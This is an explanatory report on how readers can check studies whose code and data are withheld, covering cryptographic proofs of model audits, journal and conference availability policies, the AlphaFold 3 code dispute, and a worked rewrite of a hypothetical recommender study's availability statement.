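A valid proof does not show that everyone gets the committed model. A company could run that model for the few users who request proofs and a different one for everyone else. Someone outside the company should therefore choose which visits to check, sampling from all visits after the company has committed to its logs. The company also needs a new commitment whenever it retrains the model. A public list of these commitments would show when the model changed, though not how.

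The input data may also be false. A platform that wanted to suppress an author's posts could enter a false reputation score and then prove, correctly, that the model ranked the posts low. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not detect manipulated training data. They add that an audit of Twitter would need separate evidence that the input data were valid and that the company had correctly prepared the data for the model.

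One remedy is to sign data at the source. In another 2023 post, Kang and colleagues applied this idea to sound recordings, proposing a microphone that would sign each recording as soon as it was captured. Such microphones did not exist, so they simulated the signatures and proved that they had then edited the recordings honestly. In the offer study, the shops' tills could sign each sale in the same way.

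Even if the data is true, the proof may concern the wrong quantity. The film audit tests whether an item ranks lower than the model implies. If the company had trained the model to rank certain films low, the audit would miss this bias, because the films would be where the model put them.

The software that writes the equations can also contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues did not prove that their equations matched the original models, so a valid proof could be for a slightly different calculation from the one in the original model.

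### A proof for the offer study

The headline result of the offer study would be easy to prove because it requires only counting. The firm would commit to its log and prove that 100,000 rows belong to the treated group and that 10,600 of those rows record an acceptance. Readers could then be sure that the 10.6% acceptance rate came from the committed log, without seeing any customer's record.

They could not be sure that the log was complete, because the firm could have made the lopsided exclusions described earlier before committing to it. To prevent this, the firm could commit to the list of assigned users on the first day and publish its length. If the list showed 106,000 people in each group, the firm would have to account for the missing 6,000.

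Customers could also check that they were on the list. The firm would hash each entry, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint remained. To prove that a customer was among the 212,000 people assigned, the firm would send them 18 short strings, one for each round of pairing. The customer could use these to recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

These checks would not expose invented customers. If the firm had added 600 fictitious people who accepted offers, the proof would include them like everyone else. Only an outside source, such as the shops' sales records, could show that they had never bought anything.

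## Reporting a study whose code and data cannot be released

Few published studies come with a cryptographic proof. Readers usually rely on the availability statement to find out what they can check. Authors write this statement under the rules of a journal or conference, and *Nature*, *Science* and the main computing conferences all let them withhold material, on different terms.

### What journals and conferences require

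*Our Code Policy* sets out the general rules of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, and *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026) explains how the Nature journals apply them. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) describes the policy at *Science*. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, a set of standards from which journals and funders choose. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose conferences include RecSys, awards badges to papers after reviewers have examined their code and data.

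| Rules | What authors must do | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | State whether new code is available; give it to reviewers if it is central to the paper | Reviewers, if they choose to | Code that authors can't make public, for example because it would expose participants' data; they must state any conditions for access |
| *Science* | Put all data and code in the paper or a permanent public repository | A contractor's software measured compliance after publication | Security and personal privacy, for example |
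| TOP 2025 | State what is available, share it, or have it certified, depending on what the journal chooses | An independent party, but only for certification and verification | Ethical, legal and proprietary concerns, among others |
| NeurIPS checklist | Answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" on code and data, and explain the answer | Reviewers read the answers | "No" is acceptable unless the code is central to the contribution, as in a new open-source benchmark |
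| ACM badges | Nothing, because badges are voluntary | Reviewers who examine or run the material | Reviewers can evaluate material that never becomes public |

Only TOP 2025 explicitly accepts proprietary concerns. At *Nature* and *Science*, a company that pleads trade secrecy depends on the editors' judgement.

TOP 2025 is also the easiest to satisfy at its lowest level, "Disclosed", because authors can comply by stating that nothing is available. But its "results transparency" check suits proprietary studies well because it requires no confidential data. An independent party compares the finished paper with the registration, protocol and analysis plan to see whether the authors reported their results selectively.

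The ACM gives separate badges for material that reviewers have evaluated, material that is public, and results that another team has obtained. A company could earn the badge for evaluated material by showing its code to reviewers in confidence, so readers need to check which badge a paper has.

Enforcement of data and code sharing rules is uneven. According to Pastrana, about 25% of reviewers say they have checked a paper's code. *Science* hired the company DataSeer to examine the 2,680 research papers the journal published from 2021 to 2024. All had a data availability statement, but only 69% shared data, and 41% of those that generated code shared it. The rate for code was 29% at the publisher PLOS and 8% at Taylor and Francis. The code percentages are rough, because DataSeer's software counted a paper as generating code if it named a programming environment. STM's *Driving data sharing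 at the Science family journals* reports that authors often left out the values behind their graphs, and that *Science* planned to tighten its requirement for these values in 2026.

Some journals are stricter. Under PLOS's *Code availability* policy, editors may reject a paper if its central code can't be shared. PLOS's *Materials, Software and Code Sharing* page adds that the publisher can correct or retract a paper if it later discovers undisclosed restrictions. Editors at *Nature Computational Science* enforce code sharing during review, and all 205 research articles published there since 2021 have public code. Strict rules seem to help. The Center for Open Science's *Announcing a new resource for journals and publishers* cites a finding that papers in journals with strong sharing policies were easier to reproduce, though part of the difference may arise because authors with something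 to hide submit elsewhere.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules that attach to them. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, which is a structured description of the algorithm that a computer can't run, and access to a free website for non-commercial use.

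Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal, objected that this was too little to test the paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although the paper's central claims included predictions for such molecules. The group wrote that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then nobody could be sure it matched the original. More than 650 people endorsed the letter within days, including Haibe-Kains, who had led the criticism of Google's mammography study. The total later passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

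*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She said the journal considers many factors, including biosecurity, when authors want to withhold code, and works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode. DeepMind's own justification was that it wanted to balance research use against its commercial interests, particularly Isomorphic's work on drugs, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason. It argues that *Nature* should hold companies to the same standard as everyone else, and that DeepMind could have posted a preprint until it was ready to release the code.

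Some readers of Retraction Watch sided with the company. One wanted firms to publish important advances with restrictions rather than keep them secret. Another thought the complaint was ridiculous because a dozen students with accounts could together run thousands of predictions a month. Extra accounts would get around the daily limit, but they wouldn't let anyone test a molecule that the website blocked.

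Commercial interest is a reason to withhold the code from competitors, but not from a reviewer who was already bound to confidentiality. Biosecurity would be a stronger reason for secrecy, but it wouldn't justify withholding the code from one trusted expert either.

After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced the release of the code and parameters on November 11. Only non-commercial organisations may use the parameters and their output, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The company could therefore let academics test the system without giving it to rival drug developers, and it could have offered reviewers similar terms in the spring.

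*Nature* has since made it easier to share code. In September 2024 it began offering authors Code Ocean, a service that lets reviewers run a paper's code without installing anything (UKSG, *Code Ocean and Springer Nature expand partnership across the Nature Portfolio*, 2024). In June 2026, Pastrana described a growing list of journals that require authors to submit code central to their papers for review. Neither source links these steps to AlphaFold 3, and Wankowicz and colleagues had pointed out that *Nature* already had a written policy on giving reviewers code. A reviewer in Dunbrack's position would now have a stronger claim to see the code, but *Nature* could still publish the paper without releasing the code to readers.

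### What three availability statements let a reader do

*Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* (Tantaroudas, Karachalios and McCracken, 2026) describes a chatbot for farmers on two Greek islands. The paper gives four reasons for releasing no source code, some better than others.

| Reason | How well it justifies withholding the code |
|---|---|
| The paper introduces no new algorithm or model and describes the design well enough for others to rebuild it | It explains why readers might manage without the code, not why they can't have it |
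| OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon own the models and the speech service | It covers those components, but not the code the team wrote to connect them |
| A consortium owns the software agent that runs the conversation | It is a good reason for withholding the agent |
| A grant agreement reserves rights in the team's own code, which also contains access keys and personal-data logic | The agreement may leave the team no choice, but programmers can remove access keys before publishing code |

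Anyone can still register and question the chatbot, and researchers can apply for access to the local records behind its answers. But Tantaroudas and colleagues acknowledge that the connection to those records may not always be active, so a tester might unknowingly use a different system from the one in the paper.

Xia, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and biochemical control after radical prostatectomy versus irreversible electroporation*, share only aggregate data. They compared 32 men who had their prostates removed with 18 who had their tumours treated with electric pulses. After a year, blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in 3 of the 32 and 7 of the 18. Anyone can put these four numbers into Fisher's exact test and get the published P value of 0.02. Sexual function declined in 14 of the 32 and 1 of the 18. The same test gives a P value of 0.005 for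 this difference, but the paper reports one below 0.001. The difference is still convincing, but the published P value overstates the evidence for it.

A more serious discrepancy affects the adjusted results. Doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, so the team weighted each patient to make the groups comparable:

weight = 1 / estimated probability of receiving the treatment that the patient received

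Each weight is the inverse of a probability, so it can't be less than 1. The surgery group included 13 men with the least aggressive tumours (a Gleason score of 6 or lower), so their weighted count must be at least 13, but the table gives 7. The other group had 12 such men, and the table again gives 7. Either the table contains a mistake or the team did not calculate the weights as described. This matters because the adjusted recurrence rates, 8.0% and 28.6%, depend on accounting properly for how aggressive the tumours were.

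A reader would need the individual weights or the analysis scripts to resolve the discrepancy. Xia and colleagues offer both only on request, subject to approval by an ethics committee and the hospital. This restriction is reasonable for the records of 50 identifiable men, but the team could have published the analysis scripts, which need not contain patient data.

The third statement comes from Meta. Li, Liang and Raj (2026) report in *MLE Agents* that AI agents improved the model that ranks suggested searches on a large platform. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a live test, the final model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. On the NeurIPS checklist, the team answered "No" when asked whether it provided open access to data and code, whether it disclosed everything needed to reproduce the main results, and whether it specified all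 the training details.

These answers are candid, and the paper is detailed enough for some checks. The agents tried to reduce a weighted prediction error, in which clicks counted for 0.3 and later engagement for 0.7. The two errors fell by 0.0110 and 0.0273, so the combined improvement should be

0.3 × 0.0110 + 0.7 × 0.0273 = 0.0224

which matches the published figure. An engineer could also build similar agents for another ranking model, although the original campaign took about 360,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

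But nobody outside Meta can check the 0.23%. The paper omits the number of people in each group, describes the effect on later engagement only as "directionally positive", and mentions that the new model was slower but not by how much. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors may withhold code but should still give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify the results. Li and colleagues give them a way to try the method, but not to verify the main result.

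*Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* sets a better example for companies. It presents proprietary software for interpreting blood tests, and the team deposited the code, the model and the scripts behind every table in a restricted record on Zenodo, a public research archive. Editors and reviewers can get access through the archive, and other researchers can get it by signing an agreement with the owner. Everyone else gets pseudocode, the model parameters and a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameter file. The owner still decides which researchers may see the code, but the team can't quietly replace the deposited version after somebody asks for it.

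### The smallest useful package

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing data they can release. *A multilingual heterogeneous knowledge graph framework for curriculum–vacancy–MOOC alignment* describes a recommender of online courses that uses job advertisements and course descriptions instead of students' records, so others can rerun all of it. However, the system can't learn from what students chose. Most commercial recommenders depend on data about their users' choices, so their owners have to find other things to share.

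The firm in the offer study could publish the following without revealing its ranking method or anyone's purchases.

| Item | What the firm would publish | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and versions | Hyperparameters, and the version of every library | Build a similar recommender with less guesswork |
| Head counts | People assigned, removed under each rule, and analysed, for each group | Spot lopsided exclusions |
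| Analysis code and synthetic data | Every script from the raw log to the final percentages, with artificial records to run them on | Find mistakes in the analysis |
| Predictions and outcomes | The predicted chance of acceptance and the actual response for a random sample of offers, with no other details | Check how accurate the model was |
| Noisy aggregates | Acceptances by week and type of customer, with random noise added | See whether the effect was confined to one period or group |
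| Dates of changes | When each new model or configuration went live | Compare results before and after a change |
| Fingerprints | A cryptographic commitment to each withheld file | Confirm later that an auditor received the original |

If the firm considers even the individual predictions too sensitive to release, it can sort the offers into ten bands by predicted chance of acceptance and publish the actual acceptance rate in each band.

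Because of the noise, totals for a few broad categories would be more useful than totals for many narrow ones. Suppose the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each count of acceptances. Across groups of 100,000 people, this adds a typical error of 0.02 percentage points to the difference between the groups, which is small compared with an effect of 0.6 points. If the firm splits each group into 20 segments of 5,000 people, the noise adds about 0.4 points of error to the difference in each segment, in addition to the 0.6 points of error from chance.

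### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records with the same columns and format as the real ones. A reader can run the analysis code on them but can't use them to confirm the published result, because they don't describe real people. The Journal of Financial Economics' *Data and Code* (2023) policy requires authors to supply synthetic data when they can't disclose the real data. A data editor checks that the package is complete before the journal accepts the article.

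The simplest way to make an artificial dataset is to fill each column with random values in a plausible range. This is usually enough for finding mistakes in code, and it reveals little about the real customers beyond which variables the firm recorded. The firm could also fit a statistical model to its real records and draw artificial customers from it. This would preserve patterns, such as frequent shoppers accepting more offers, but it might also reproduce an unusual individual, like the trade customer who spent 60,000 euros. Differential privacy can reduce that risk.

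A reader can also test the offer study's scripts on invented records for which the right answer is known. The reader could create 106,000 people per group and have exactly 10,600 in each accept an offer, so that the recommender has no effect, then mark 6,000 of the treated people who accepted nothing as never having opened a recommended offer. If the firm's scripts remove these "inactive" people, along with 6,000 control users chosen at random, the output will be about 10.0% for the control group and 10.6% for the treated group. The reader could thus show, without seeing any customer's record, that the exclusion rule can produce the published effect by itself. This works only if the firm releases the script that applies the exclusions as well as the one that calculates the percentages.

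### Reasons, a route to checking, and claims

Authors should give a separate reason for each thing they withhold. Citing "privacy and confidentiality" for everything makes it easy to hold back items that neither reason covers, such as Xia and colleagues' analysis scripts. If a contract prevents release, authors should name the other party and give the restriction's end date, so that readers know whom to ask and when to try again.

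"Available on reasonable request" is a weak promise when the authors decide what is reasonable. The availability statement should name someone else to receive requests, such as an archive or a certification agency like cascad. It should also set a deadline for an answer, say who pays, and commit the authors to publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them. The authors need to arrange this before submission, because an archive or agency can't check a study it doesn't know about.

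The paper should then claim no more than its evidence supports. Tantaroudas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally evaluated their chatbot, yet conclude that this kind of assistant is "more trustworthy" than one built on a self-hosted model. Li and colleagues write that the benefit comes from how they organised the agents' work and not from the underlying language model, but concede that they never tried another model. Reviewers could have caught both problems without code or data.

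### The offer study's statement, rewritten

The firm and its university partners might originally have written this:

> We built the recommender on an open-source library, linked below. Table 1 contains the data that support our findings. We cannot share further data or code because of privacy and commercial confidentiality.

A reader learns almost nothing from it about what the firm withheld or how anyone could check the result. With the package described above, the authors could write this instead:

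> We drew 200,000 users at random and assigned exactly 100,000 to each group. We removed nobody. The experiment ran from June 1 to June 30, 2026, and we counted each person once, on the day they first accepted an offer. On June 14 we replaced version 3.1 of the recommender with version 3.2. Before that date, 4,400 control users and 4,610 treated users accepted an offer. From that date on, another 5,600 control users and 5,990 treated users accepted one. The supplement contains our hyperparameters, the version numbers of all libraries, every script from the raw log to Table 1, and a synthetic file on which the scripts run. It also gives the predicted chance of acceptance and the actual response for 10,000 randomly chosen offers, and weekly acceptances for new and existing customers. We added noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each weekly count. We withhold the ranking code, model parameters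 and ranking weights because competitors could copy them and sellers could use them to manipulate the ranking. We withhold individual records to protect our customers' privacy. Our contracts with the shops prevent us from sharing their sales records before January 1, 2029. We published fingerprints of both versions of the recommender and their configurations before they went live. The university's data archive holds the raw log and all withheld code until 2036. Any researcher can ask the archive to rerun our analysis or admit an independent auditor. The archive decides within 30 days and publishes its reasons for any refusal. The firm has paid for the first three checks in advance. In this experiment, 10.6% of people with the recommender accepted an offer, compared with 10.0% of those who used the app as before. We did not test whether a simple list of best-selling offers would have done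 as well. Nobody outside the firm has yet checked the raw log.

If the firm had made the lopsided exclusions, an honest version of the first paragraph would give equal acceptance rates before anyone was removed, and the authors would have to withdraw their claim that the recommender had an effect.
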